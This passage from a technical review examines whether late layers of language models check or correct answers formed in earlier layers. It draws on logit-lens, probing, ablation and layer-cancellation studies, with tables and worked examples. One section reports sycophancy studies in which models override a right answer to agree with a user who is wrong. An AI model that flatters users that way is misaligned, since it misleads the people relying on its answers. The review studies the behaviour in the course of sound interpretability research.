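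This experiment also bears on verification, although Rana did not design it to test that. When Rana shifted vectors at 90% of the depth towards a randomly chosen third answer, the models gave that answer in 82–95% of cases. The remaining layers therefore let wrong answers through about as often as right ones, but a working checker there should have stopped more of the wrong ones. However, Llama 3.1 8B has only about three layers left at that depth, so a check could have happened earlier.

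Earlier shifts worked less often. In Llama 3.2 1B, a shift at the jump layer equal to 17% of the vector's length corrected 36% of the wrong answers. Later layers may cancel such a shift because the new answer conflicts with the question. They may instead keep adding the original answer, which they gather from other tokens, without comparing anything. Rana's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

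In the three larger models, 52–60% of wrong answers were near misses, meaning that the model picked the right option when Rana turned the question into multiple choice. For these near misses, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest at the jump layer, compared with fourth to eighth nearest for other errors. So the right answer was often a close competitor with 29–53% of the layers still to run, depending on the model, but the model still got the question wrong. Rana selected these cases because the model failed, so they can't show how many other errors the later layers correct.

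### Answers spread over a longer text

In a model that reasons in writing, an answer can develop across tokens as well as layers. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at various points and trained probes to predict which letter the model would finally choose. On MMLU questions, probes on layers 20 to 60 could do this, with a sharp improvement at layer 20, about a third of the way through the model. (In their main text, Boppana and colleagues describe the useful layers more loosely as the second half.)

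Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. A linear probe that read one token at a time reached at most 31.9%, barely above the 28.2% of a control probe trained on random labels. A probe that learned to weight and combine the vectors of all the tokens so far reached 88.0%. The answer is apparently concentrated at certain tokens, so a researcher who looked only at the latest token would conclude that the model had not yet reached an answer.

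On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same layers were informative, but the best accuracy was only 67.8%. Accuracy also rose gradually as the reasoning got longer, whereas on MMLU it was high almost from the start. Harder questions required more text but not noticeably deeper layers, which agrees with what Hu and colleagues inferred from their skipping tests. Part of the accuracy gap may arise because Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without retraining.

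The depths from these experiments vary widely, even within the 8-billion-parameter Llama models:

| Model and task | Readout | Layer where the answer appears | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | Nearest centroid | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, one-token facts | Tuned lens | about 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, last digit of a sum | Linear probe | 19 of 32 | 59% |
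| Llama 3 8B Instruct, whole sum | Logit lens | 23–31 of 32 | 72–97% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, harder additions | Logit lens | 35–40 of 44 | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | Probe over all tokens | 20 of about 60 | 33% |

The tuned-lens row comes from Gupta and colleagues, who recorded the layer at which a correctly recalled answer first reached the top rank. The first token of a multi-token answer reached it at a later layer than a single-token answer did. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer appeared around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has written "New", for example, it needs far fewer layers to predict "York". The layer recorded for a multi-token answer therefore depends on which token the researcher examines.

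### What each readout can miss or add

The logit lens detects an answer only if the model has already stored it in the directions that the output matrix reads. Rana tested how much information about the answer lies outside those directions by removing every vector's components along the output directions of all 62 answer names. In Llama 3.1 8B, matching vectors to the nearest centroid still identified the answer in 94% of cases, the same as before the removal. A model can therefore have an answer that the logit lens doesn't show. This weakens the arithmetic evidence, most of which comes from the logit lens.

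Trained readouts have the opposite weakness, because they can exploit clues that the model has not yet turned into an answer. For instance, a Japanese-sounding name makes Japan a good guess. Rana could identify a model's answer from the spelling of the question alone in 11–18% of cases, compared with 6–8% for shuffled answers. In the layer just before the jump, the answer could be identified from the real vectors in 28–35% of cases, so some information about it was readable there, but shifting the vectors between centroids almost never led to the right answer.

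Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models*, used the model's own upper layers to read out predictions from intermediate layers. SimLens runs the whole prompt up to layer l, then keeps only the vectors for the start token and a candidate answer token. It passes both through the remaining layers and reads the prediction from the answer token's vector. Unlike the tuned lens, it needs no training, but it requires a task with a short list of one-token answers.

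Ma and colleagues compared the methods on ARC, a set of school science questions, using the 32-layer LLaMA-7B. SimLens's accuracy rose above its starting level at layer 14 and matched the full model's by layer 18. The logit lens began to improve only at layer 21 and remained less accurate than SimLens until layer 28. A tuned lens trained on ARC reached its best accuracy, 70.6%, at layer 29, while SimLens reached the same figure at layer 24. The tuned lens also transferred poorly to yes/no questions from another dataset, BoolQ, where its accuracy was at most 52.6%, compared with 83.9% for the logit lens and 84.9% for SimLens.

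LLaMA-7B may not have its answer by layer 18, because SimLens runs all the later layers and they may produce the answer from what the two vectors contain. Those layers could no longer attend to the text of the question, yet accuracy did not drop. If they normally checked an answer by attending to the question again, accuracy should have dropped, unless the two vectors already contained a good enough summary of the question.

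Ma and colleagues had also fine-tuned the models on these datasets, which may have made the answers easier to extract. When they supplied a wrong option as the candidate token instead of the right answer, accuracy on ARC at layer 32 fell from 61.4% to 48.2%. Some of what SimLens recovers may come from the candidate that the experimenter supplies.

### After the leading answer settles

In many runs the leading token stops changing several layers before the end. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied what the remaining layers do. They used the logit lens to follow 60,000 tokens of news text through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, and analysed the cases where the leading token had settled by 85% of the depth. After the leading token, the second-placed token tended to settle next, then the third, and so on. They propose that the model works through a series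 of separate tasks, one for each rank. A simple classifier identified the next rank to settle from a layer's vector with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

The pattern also appeared in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, down to the fourth rank. An untrained model has learned nothing that could be checked, so the order alone is not evidence of verification. The order might not require separate tasks either. Among tens of thousands of scores, the gap between neighboring ranks is usually largest at the top and shrinks further down. If the scores have an exponential tail, the expected gap between ranks k and k + 1 is proportional to 1/k. Small additions from late layers will then reorder the lower ranks more easily than the higher ones.

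Lioubashevski and colleagues offer an intervention as causal evidence for their proposal. They paired tokens with the same final prediction, copied a vector from the run where the top prediction settled early into the run where it settled late, and checked whether the top prediction in the second run then settled at once. It often did if the vector came from the settling layer or later, and almost never did if it came from an earlier layer. This is consistent with an internal signal to move on to the next rank. But before the settling layer, the top prediction can by definition still change, so the difference could arise without such a signal.

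The second-ranked tokens do contain useful information. When GPT-2 XL's top prediction was wrong, the second-ranked token was right 32.0% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17.1% of the time if it kept changing up to the last layer. So in about a third of the cases where it settled early, the right token stayed in second place for seven layers or more and the model did not move it to first.

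Late layers can also change the model's confidence without changing its answer. If two candidate tokens differ by 2 in their logits and all others have negligible probability, the more likely one has a probability of 88%. Halving the difference lowers that to 73%, but the same token remains the most likely. Curth and colleagues saw a similar dip in the probability of the family words near the final layer. Such a change can improve calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Earlier studies had linked calibration to parts of the final layer, including "entropy neurons", which adjust how widely the model spreads its probabilities. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) studied calibration across all layers of several open models.

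A change in confidence would resemble checking if it were larger for doubtful answers than for sound ones. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens to look for such differences in five models on 12 datasets. The probability of the final answer changed in largely the same way across layers whether the model was certain or uncertain, which suggests that doubtful answers get no special treatment. But they tracked only the token that the model finally produced, so if a late layer rejected a wrong candidate, their curves would show its replacement rising but not the rejection.

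*LayerLens*, a report from the University at Buffalo, looks at predictions that improve in rank only in the last quarter of the layers. Among 32,453 tokens of ordinary text, 86.1% of these predictions were wrong. If late layers mainly replaced wrong tokens with right ones, most of these predictions should be right. However, predictions may improve late because the token is hard to predict, so the figure doesn't show that the late layers caused the errors.

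## Late layers that overturn a wrong intermediate answer

The closest evidence for late correction comes from Deng, who tracked how 17 models from three families reach their answers to short questions. In many of these models, the middle layers favour the wrong answer on questions that the model eventually gets right, and later layers reverse this. Deng calls this a "wrong-dip".

### How to measure a wrong preference

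Deng wrote 278 pairs of short contexts. The two contexts in a pair differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer, and both have the same two candidate answers. The change flips a value in 200 pairs, adds an explicit negation in 48 and concerns permission in 30. An invented pair in this style would be "The lamp is on. The room is" (context a) and "The lamp is not on. The room is" (context b), with the candidates "bright" and "dark". At every layer, Deng computes the answer margin in each context and subtracts one from the other:

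margin(x, l) = logit of "bright" − logit of "dark", in context x at layer l

DiD(l) = margin(a, l) − margin(b, l)

This difference-in-differences cancels tendencies that both contexts share. For example, if the model adds 1 to the margin in both contexts because "bright" is the more common word, the subtraction removes that 1.

Suppose the final margins are +3 in context a and −2 in context b, so DiD is +5. If the margins at a middle layer are +0.5 and +1.2, DiD there is −0.7, which means adding "not" has made "bright" more likely. The wrong word must then be ahead in at least one context, because DiD would be positive if the right word were ahead in both. For each pair, Deng records the DiD that is largest in magnitude among those with the opposite sign to the final value, between 25% and 90% of the depth. Deng also records the last depth at which DiD has that opposite sign.

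"Wrong" here means opposite to the model's final decision. The models got at least 97% of the pairs right, so this rarely differs from being incorrect. A bigger problem is that the largest excursion toward the wrong answer over many layers will usually be above zero even if the margins only fluctuate around zero. A small excursion therefore doesn't show that the model had settled on the wrong answer.

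The reversals also happen earlier than "late" implies. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, where Deng found that preferences settled especially late, the intermediate preference last disagreed with the output 55–59% of the way through the layers, on average. Many of these reversals may simply happen while the middle layers are still computing the answer.

### Transplanted vectors and differences between families

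The dip might be an artifact of the logit lens. To rule this out, Deng copied middle-layer vectors into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there. The model then tended to produce the wrong token, so the vectors carry the wrong answer in a form that later layers can use. In the original run, however, those layers could attend to the word "not", which the neutral prompt lacks. The experiment therefore shows what the middle layers had written, but not how the later layers reversed it.

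The transplant also exposed a serious error in the logit lens. For Llama, the lens gave an average dip of 0.72, about 30 times the 0.023 given by the transplant measure. Deng therefore uses only the transplant measure to compare families. The table shows how much larger the dip was in each instruction-tuned model than in its base model.

| Model | Change in dip with instruction tuning | Paired t |
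|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

Instruction tuning enlarged the dip in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters and slightly reduced it in Llama 3 8B. The Qwen3 result could be due to chance. Llama answers these questions about as well with hardly any dip, so not every accurate model needs late reversal.

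Deng's training experiments suggest the same. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with a penalty on wrong margins in the middle layers cut the dip by 67–70%, and accuracy on new items was 99.6% or higher. Fine-tuning on the same data without the penalty produced perfect accuracy, but it made the dip 2.8 times as large in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Deng also trained Qwen2.5 7B to reverse a preference it already had. The model's output reversed perfectly, but its middle layers kept much of the old preference. In this case, the late layers overturned the middle ones because training had rewarded the opposite answer, which doesn't require judging which answer was correct.

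### Weakening the late layers

Silencing the last 15% of layers lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy only from 0.98 to 0.95. To see which answers depended on those layers, Deng sorted the items into thirds by the size of their dip in the intact model. Silencing the layers flipped the answer for 11.0% of the items with the largest dips and for none of those with the smallest. On another 200 pairs about who did what to whom, which Deng calls role binding, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. In Llama 3 8B they were 6.7% and 0%.

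The contrast is clear, although 11.0% of a third of the pairs is only about ten items. The last 15% of layers do little on this task, since nearly all the answers are already right without them.

Compressing late layers gave similar results. When Deng replaced the weight matrices of late MLPs with low-rank approximations in small Qwen2.5 models, high-dip items were three to seven times as likely to flip. Flips after rounding all the weights to 8 bits showed no such pattern. Deng also removed an eighth of the layers, all from the late part of the network, in two larger models. The items that failed had an average dip of 1.22 in Qwen2.5 7B and 1.94 in Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.43 and 0.62 for those that didn't.

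Deng interprets this as the loss of late layers that correct a wrong intermediate answer, but two results don't fit that interpretation well. Removing half the MLP channels in the middle layers also harmed high-dip items more than others in both of the larger models, so the dip may partly mark items that any structural damage would upset. The Llama averages are also far above the 0.023 measured with the transplant, so they presumably come from the logit lens. The lens readings apparently predict which answers will fail in a model whose middle layers barely push towards the wrong token, and it isn't clear what those readings reflect.

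Deng's results count against the simpler explanation that high-dip items are just the ones on which the model is least confident. The model's final margin predicted fairly well which items would fail under rounding (rank correlations of −0.30 to −0.35), but the dip hardly predicted them (+0.06 to +0.12), so the two measures must capture different things.

All of this work comes from one independent researcher, mostly with a single training run per condition and with short constructed items that the model answers in one token. Deng also tested 96 pairs of more natural short scenes. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote its answers freely, silencing the late layers flipped 50% of high-dip items and 36% of low-dip ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). When Deng instead compared the model's probabilities for whole answer phrases, and measured the dip in the same way, 48% of high-dip items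 flipped and no low-dip ones did. So the effect isn't limited to single tokens, but there is little evidence for it in free writing.

### Late layers that replace right answers

An older experiment found that late layers can also make answers less accurate. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with systematically swapped labels, such as "positive" for every negative review. They decoded each layer with the logit lens and compared these runs with runs on correctly labelled examples. Accuracy was similar in the early layers, then diverged at about the same depth on almost every dataset, between layers 13 and 14 in the 28-layer GPT-J. After that point, accuracy fell in the runs with swapped labels.

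Zeroing all of GPT-J's layers after the sixteenth raised its average accuracy on prompts with falsely labelled examples from 37.4% to 47.7%. Zeroing only the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well (47.6%), while zeroing only the MLPs made little difference (38.0%). With correctly labelled examples, removing the late layers lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that attend to similar earlier examples and copy their labels. Removing five such heads, out of several hundred, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with false labels and prompts with correct ones. In GPT-NeoX-20B, however, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point.

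These late layers are arguably doing what they were pretrained to do, which is to predict likely text. After 40 consistently swapped labels, a swapped label is the most likely continuation, even though it is false. In Deng's pairs, the most likely continuation is also the true one, so a late layer that only improves the prediction would appear to correct errors.

In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) found the same decline in more recent models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and versions of both trained for early decoding. They used this finding to build a safeguard in which the model stops at the first layer where its confidence passes a threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, the model answers again without the examples. For many thresholds, this limited the harm from false examples while keeping most of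 the benefit of correct ones. Stopping early would not help a model whose late layers reliably checked its answers.

Negation is the closest comparison with Deng's pairs, and the evidence on it conflicts. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". From a chosen layer onwards, they restricted attention heads to the first token and the current one. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 57.6% to 65.4% in Qwen2.5. These are the best results over all possible starting layers, so they overstate the gain, but the best starting layer was always in the second half of the model. In Llama, attention around layer 14 was necessary for handling the negation, attention around layer 17 worked against it, and much later layers hardly mattered.

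The choice of items may explain why the late layers helped in one study and hurt in the other. Deng's models answered nearly every pair correctly, whereas Zhou and colleagues used prompts that the models got right only about half the time. The errors often came from a strong association, such as the one between "amphibian" and "frog". Late layers seem to add whatever evidence is available, which may include a misleading association.

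Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, seem at first to show the same late override of a right answer, but in one of them there was little to override. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a user's wrong opinion to exam questions and decoded the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The user's answer pulled clearly ahead at about layer 19, but the right answer had never built up a strong lead in these runs.

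Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared runs in which a model gave in to the user with runs in which it resisted. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap in answer scores between the two groups peaked at layer 19 of 26, at more than twice its final size. In Mistral 7B it peaked only two layers from the end, and in Llama 3.1 70B it was largest at the final layer. Pandey interprets the early peaks as a right answer that later layers override, but the gap can shrink even if the right answer never led in the runs where the model gave in. If the override is real, it seems to fade in the largest model, whereas Deng's dips grew with size in Qwen2.5.

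Late layers can also overturn an intermediate answer in models that process images. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) reports such reversals both when the text misleads the model and when the model answers correctly. A late reversal alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate either an error or a correction.

### Correcting without checking

Late layers may correct an error just by adding the same evidence every time, as in the toy example with Rome and Paris. Two detailed studies show that a model can do something that closely resembles checking but is simpler.

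In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the plain question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated question in 37–71% of cases. Repetition was more common when the model was more confident in that answer. A checker should show the opposite pattern, because a well-known answer should be easier to exclude.

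In Gemma 3 12B, the word "not" shifted the vector at the last token in nearly the same direction on every question, with an average cosine similarity to the mean shift of 0.85 at layer 22. Subtracting that shared direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Downstream, some heads attended less to "Spain", which weakened the recall of "Madrid", and some MLP neurons promoted a favoured alternative such as "Paris". These neurons promoted similar cities whichever city the question excluded. The model repeated the excluded answer more often when that answer was also its favoured alternative. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model suppresses the original answer and promotes a replacement, but doesn't use the original answer to work out what to exclude.

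A late change in the answer can also be a second step of the calculation. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma 2 9B examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". They argue that the model first computes the ordinary sum and that heads in later layers then add one. When they replaced the outputs of six of these heads with outputs from a run on ordinary addition, accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Early decoding could well show the answer change from 6 to 7, which would look like a correction.

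Base-8 addition tests whether such heads respond to actual errors, because the decimal sum needs adjusting only when the digits carry in base 8. The model failed to make the full adjustment in 83–84% of the cases that needed one and changed 7% of the sums that were already right. It had learned an operation from the examples but was poor at detecting when the decimal sum was wrong.

### An experiment that could separate the two

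In the Colosseum example, the late layers add 1.0 to Rome's margin over Paris when Rome leads by 1.5, and 2.5 when Paris leads by 1.5. They could produce these numbers without checking the answer. Suppose they always add 1.75 towards Rome and also subtract half of whatever margin reaches them. They then add 1.75 − 0.75 = 1.0 in the first case and 1.75 + 0.75 = 2.5 in the second. Asking about the Louvre doesn't distinguish this from a check, because the constant push then favours Paris and the late layers still support Paris when it leads.

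A better test raises one candidate's lead in small steps, both when that candidate is right and when it is wrong. The table shows how the late layers' contribution to the margin would change if the experimenter increased Rome's incoming lead from 1 to 2.

| What the late layers do | Colosseum prompt (Rome is right) | Louvre prompt (Rome is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Add fixed evidence for the right city | 0 | 0 |
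| Also subtract half of any lead | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Subtract half of a wrong lead only | 0 | −0.5 |

The last row is the only one in which the response to the same candidate depends on whether that candidate fits the question. Deng's pairs would suit this test, because the same word is right in one context and wrong in the other. But Deng varied the strength of the late layers and did not change the candidate they received, so the results are consistent with all three rows.

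Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a graded test of this kind on a related task, in which models judge written statements true or false. In each of four models they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' activity in steps from its normal value to the value it takes on the opposite statement, and measured how the contribution E of each later component changed:

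E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose, which runs from +1 (normal) to −1 (fully reversed). Of the 81 components tested, 68 fitted a sloping straight line, whereas a component that switches on when the verdict goes wrong would give a flat line with a bend. For 52 of them the slope γ was negative, so they always oppose the main signal, even in an undamaged model.

The same slope also fit true and false statements, and only the constant term differed. This matches the middle row of the table. It also offers a different explanation of self-repair, in which later layers make up for a removed component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured this repair and found it incomplete. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, much of the repair occurs because later layers always oppose the signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition, and no layer has to detect that anything is wrong.

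They tested single neurons and similarly small components, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The test could miss a check that involves many components at once, or one that occurs in a task where the model has to produce the answer itself.

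## Neighbouring layers that partly cancel each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in many models each layer, not just the late ones, partly undoes the contribution of the layer just before it. This cancellation occurs on nearly every token of ordinary text, unlike late reversals of wrong answers, which occur on particular questions.

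### How to measure the cancellation

Patrawala and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the contributions c(l) and c(l+1) that two neighbouring layers make at the same token. Csordás and colleagues used the same measure to compare a layer with the whole stream.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and layer 10 added (2, 2) and layer 11 added (−2, 1). The dot product is −4 + 2 = −2 and the lengths are 2.83 and 2.24, so the cosine similarity is −2 / (2.83 × 2.24), or −0.32. Together the layers add (0, 3), so layer 11 has cancelled all of layer 10's first component and increased the second by half. The similarity can therefore be only mildly negative even when one layer completely cancels another in one direction. It can also exaggerate a small effect, because it ignores length. If layer 11 had added only (−0.2, 0.1), the similarity would be the same, but layer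 11 would have removed just a tenth of the first component.

Over about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 in five of the seven model families tested (Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen2). It was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, and in some cases as low as −0.4. Layers further apart mostly wrote in perpendicular or similar directions. The negative similarity was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

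Chance would not produce such values. The similarity between random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Real contributions cluster in fewer directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared adjacent layers at different tokens. Those similarities averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The researchers count any similarity below −0.1 as a correction.

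The size of the effect is less certain. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, reran the released procedure on the same main model and got an average of −0.123 across the layers from about one-eighth to five-eighths of the depth. They also found weak cancellation in Phi-3-mini after subtracting each layer's average contribution, so the effect's absence in that model depends on how one measures it.

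### Training and token type

The cancellation develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training. It had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and then grew stronger and spread to more layers.

The paper counted corrections at each token in long answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote to 100 requests. A newline had 12.4 on average and "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation ranked high, while the marker that opens the text had none. The paper suggests that corrections are more common where a token's meaning depends on its context. Consistent with this, a separate test on long documents found that corrections per token rose by about one for each additional 1,000 tokens of context.

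However, part of the ranking may come from the prompt format. "Jul" and "Today" each occurred exactly 100 times, so they probably belong to a fixed header before each request. Their high scores are therefore weak evidence about dates in general.

### Changing what the next layer receives

Two layers could write in opposite directions because both respond to something earlier in the stream. To test whether the second responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the first layer's contribution in the second layer's input:

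input = h(l) + (1 + α)c(l)

At α = 1 the contribution is doubled, and at α = −1 it is removed. The next layer's opposition to the contribution increased almost linearly with α. The correction therefore depends on the layer's input, as the generate-then-check claim requires of late layers. But a layer that always subtracts a fixed share of its input would also produce a linear relationship.

When Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed a layer's contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector. This resembles the self-repair seen after parts of a model are deleted, but it may have a simpler cause, because they found that the next MLP writes partly in that direction anyway. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the next MLP would add 0.21 times the previous contribution if that contribution were missing from its input. The contribution's presence lowers this by 0.34, to −0.13.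 Removing the contribution therefore brings the figure back to +0.21, even if the layer has no way to detect the loss.

Patrawala and colleagues then asked whether the next layer shrinks the whole contribution evenly or cancels only parts of it. They used the layer's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that gives its approximate response JΔ to a small change Δ in its input. They averaged J with its transpose to make it symmetric, which doesn't change the component of the response along Δ, and then calculated the eigenvectors of the result. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the layer multiplies the change in the stream by 1 + λ. It therefore cancels the change when λ is −1, has no effect on it when λ is 0, and increases it by half when λ is +0.5. Eigenvalues of −1 and +0.5 along the two axes would turn (2, 2) into (0, 3), as in the example above.

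For each of 50 cases with a correction, Patrawala and colleagues looked at the 50 eigenvectors that carried the largest share of the previous layer's contribution. The eigenvalues formed two groups, one near −1 and the other near +0.5, whereas in 50 cases without a correction they clustered around zero. If the next layer reduced the contribution evenly, the eigenvalues would form a single negative group, so Patrawala and colleagues concluded that the layer cancels the contribution selectively. But the 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, and no one has shown that they correspond to recognisable concepts.

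### The propose-and-reject reading

These results led them to a hypothesis they call propose-and-reject, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next, which can gather more context through attention, removes the unsuitable ones. Their example is the token "202" in "1,808,202". One layer might add vectors for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might cancel the first two.

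This would be a small generate-and-check cycle between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues say they did not explicitly test it, and the example is hypothetical. They also found that MLPs, which can't read other tokens, do most of the cancelling, though attention could still supply the context that an MLP then uses.

Layers might instead be clearing information that the model no longer needs. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) documented this in a four-layer model in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. The output of one first-layer head stayed in the residual stream through the second layer, and then six third-layer heads removed about 91% of it. When the researchers kept those six heads from copying that output, 91% of it remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally. The removal therefore depended on what the first-layer head had written,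 but nothing suggests that what it wrote was wrong. Patrawala and colleagues object that clearing doesn't explain why the cancelling happens in the very next layer, since the information would then be available to only one layer.

They also considered whether normalisation causes the cancellation. Normalisation removes the length of the residual stream vector from each layer's input, so a layer might add too much and the next layer might then reduce it. But the effect persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which apply normalisation differently.

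### Gates that leak

Dam and Gopalakrishnan offer an explanation that requires no selection at all. Most current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron adds

φ(g · z)(u · z)d

to the stream. Here z is the normalised input, g, u and d are the neuron's gate, input and output weights, and φ is usually a function called SiLU. SiLU is slightly negative when the gate score g · z is below zero, so a "closed" gate still lets a little through with its sign reversed. Take a neuron whose output weights point the same way as its input weights, and suppose u · z is 2. With a gate score of +1 it adds 1.46 times d. With a score of −1 it subtracts 0.54 times d, and so weakens the direction it has just read.

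In the middle layers of ten gated models, 62–83% of gates were closed at a given token, and 53–91% of neurons were of this kind. Together, these neurons shrink the average direction in an MLP's input, regardless of which layer added it.

A slightly negative gate reverses a neuron's effect, so a neuron whose weights would normally strengthen the direction it reads can weaken it instead. This explains how cancellation can occur in earlier layers, even though the weights alone suggest it would come late. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examined 12 models and found that, judging by their weights, early-middle layers mostly contain neurons that strengthen what they read, while later layers tend more towards neurons that weaken it.

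If the next layer were rejecting particular proposals, it should damp what the previous layer wrote at this token more than what that layer wrote at another token. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the MLP damped the token's own vector 1–12% less than the other token's vector in all ten models. The two groups of eigenvalues also appeared for the other token's vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, 41% of the main directions for that vector had eigenvalues below −0.75, compared with 37% for the token's own vector.

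They also removed the leak by continuing to train two pretrained models while gradually reducing the negative part of the gate function to zero. They trained control versions on the same text without that change.

| Model | Similarity before | After normal training | After removing the leak | Increase in loss from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.184 | −0.170 | +0.021 | 0.165 |
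| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.222 | −0.181 | +0.148 | 0.341 |

The cancellation disappeared in both models, which is strong evidence that it depends on the leak. The models also got worse at predicting text, possibly because they needed the cancellation or just because they needed more training to adapt to the new function.

This makes the propose-and-reject reading much less likely as a general account, but it doesn't rule out selective removal of some features. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested directions in the stream without identifying what they represent. The next layer also reinforced 29% of the main directions in the token's own vector but only 16% of those in the other token's, so its effects on the two differ. Pythia-160m, which has no gates, also shows cancellation, through neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights.

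Erasing may be useful for reasons other than correcting errors. To revise a value, a standard layer has to write the difference between the old value and the new one. In *Deep Delta Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models whose layers can instead overwrite a chosen direction. The simplest version had a slightly lower loss than a standard model (2.848 against 2.854), and a version without the erasing step had a higher loss than both (2.861). These are single training runs, and the researchers didn't measure cancellation between neighbouring layers.

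### Features read from a single layer

Cancellation complicates methods that interpret one layer at a time. One such method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a vector into a few features, which researchers then label with concepts. The autoencoder may find a "thousand" feature in layer 10's output that layer 11 then removes, or a feature in layer 11's output that only cancels something from layer 10.

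Patrawala and colleagues think this helps explain why, in an earlier study, more than half of the active features had labels with little or no relevance to the text. It might also explain why researchers who steer a model by adding a feature sometimes have to amplify it to ten times its highest natural value. They tested neither suggestion. If the gates shrink most directions anyway, a feature that the next layer weakens has not necessarily been rejected.

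Direct logit attribution, which divides the answer margin among components, has the same weakness. Janiak and colleagues gave their small model the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". According to this method, the first-layer head raised "bottom" relative to "top". But the head's apparent contribution hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so it was not using the prompt to choose the word. Across other prompts, the later heads that erased this head's output cancelled about 61% of its apparent effect on average. Someone who looked only at those later heads could mistake this erasure for a check on the answer.

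### Correction before there is an answer

The location of the cancellation doesn't fit a division into layers that generate and layers that verify. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is most active between layers 4 and 20 of 32. Rana could identify most of the model's factual answers only from layer 15 onwards. Much of the cancelling therefore happens before there is a readable answer to check. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the erasing also happened mostly in the first half of the layers.

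The cancellation also does not appear to depend on truth. Patrawala and colleagues measured it on general text and did not sort their examples by whether the model was right. The nearly straight line in their scaling test resembles what Ahmad and colleagues saw in models judging true and false statements, where most later components opposed the main signal by a fixed proportion. To verify answers, a layer would have to cancel "Paris" more strongly after "The Colosseum is in" than after "The Louvre is in", with the same amount of "Paris" in its input. Neither Patrawala and colleagues nor Dam and Gopalakrishnan made such a comparison.

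## Arithmetic error detection that happens before the sum is computed

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that four small models checked written sums mostly in their middle layers and computed sums mostly in their higher layers. This is the reverse of the order expected if later layers verify answers computed earlier. The models therefore accepted wrong sums that they could have worked out correctly.

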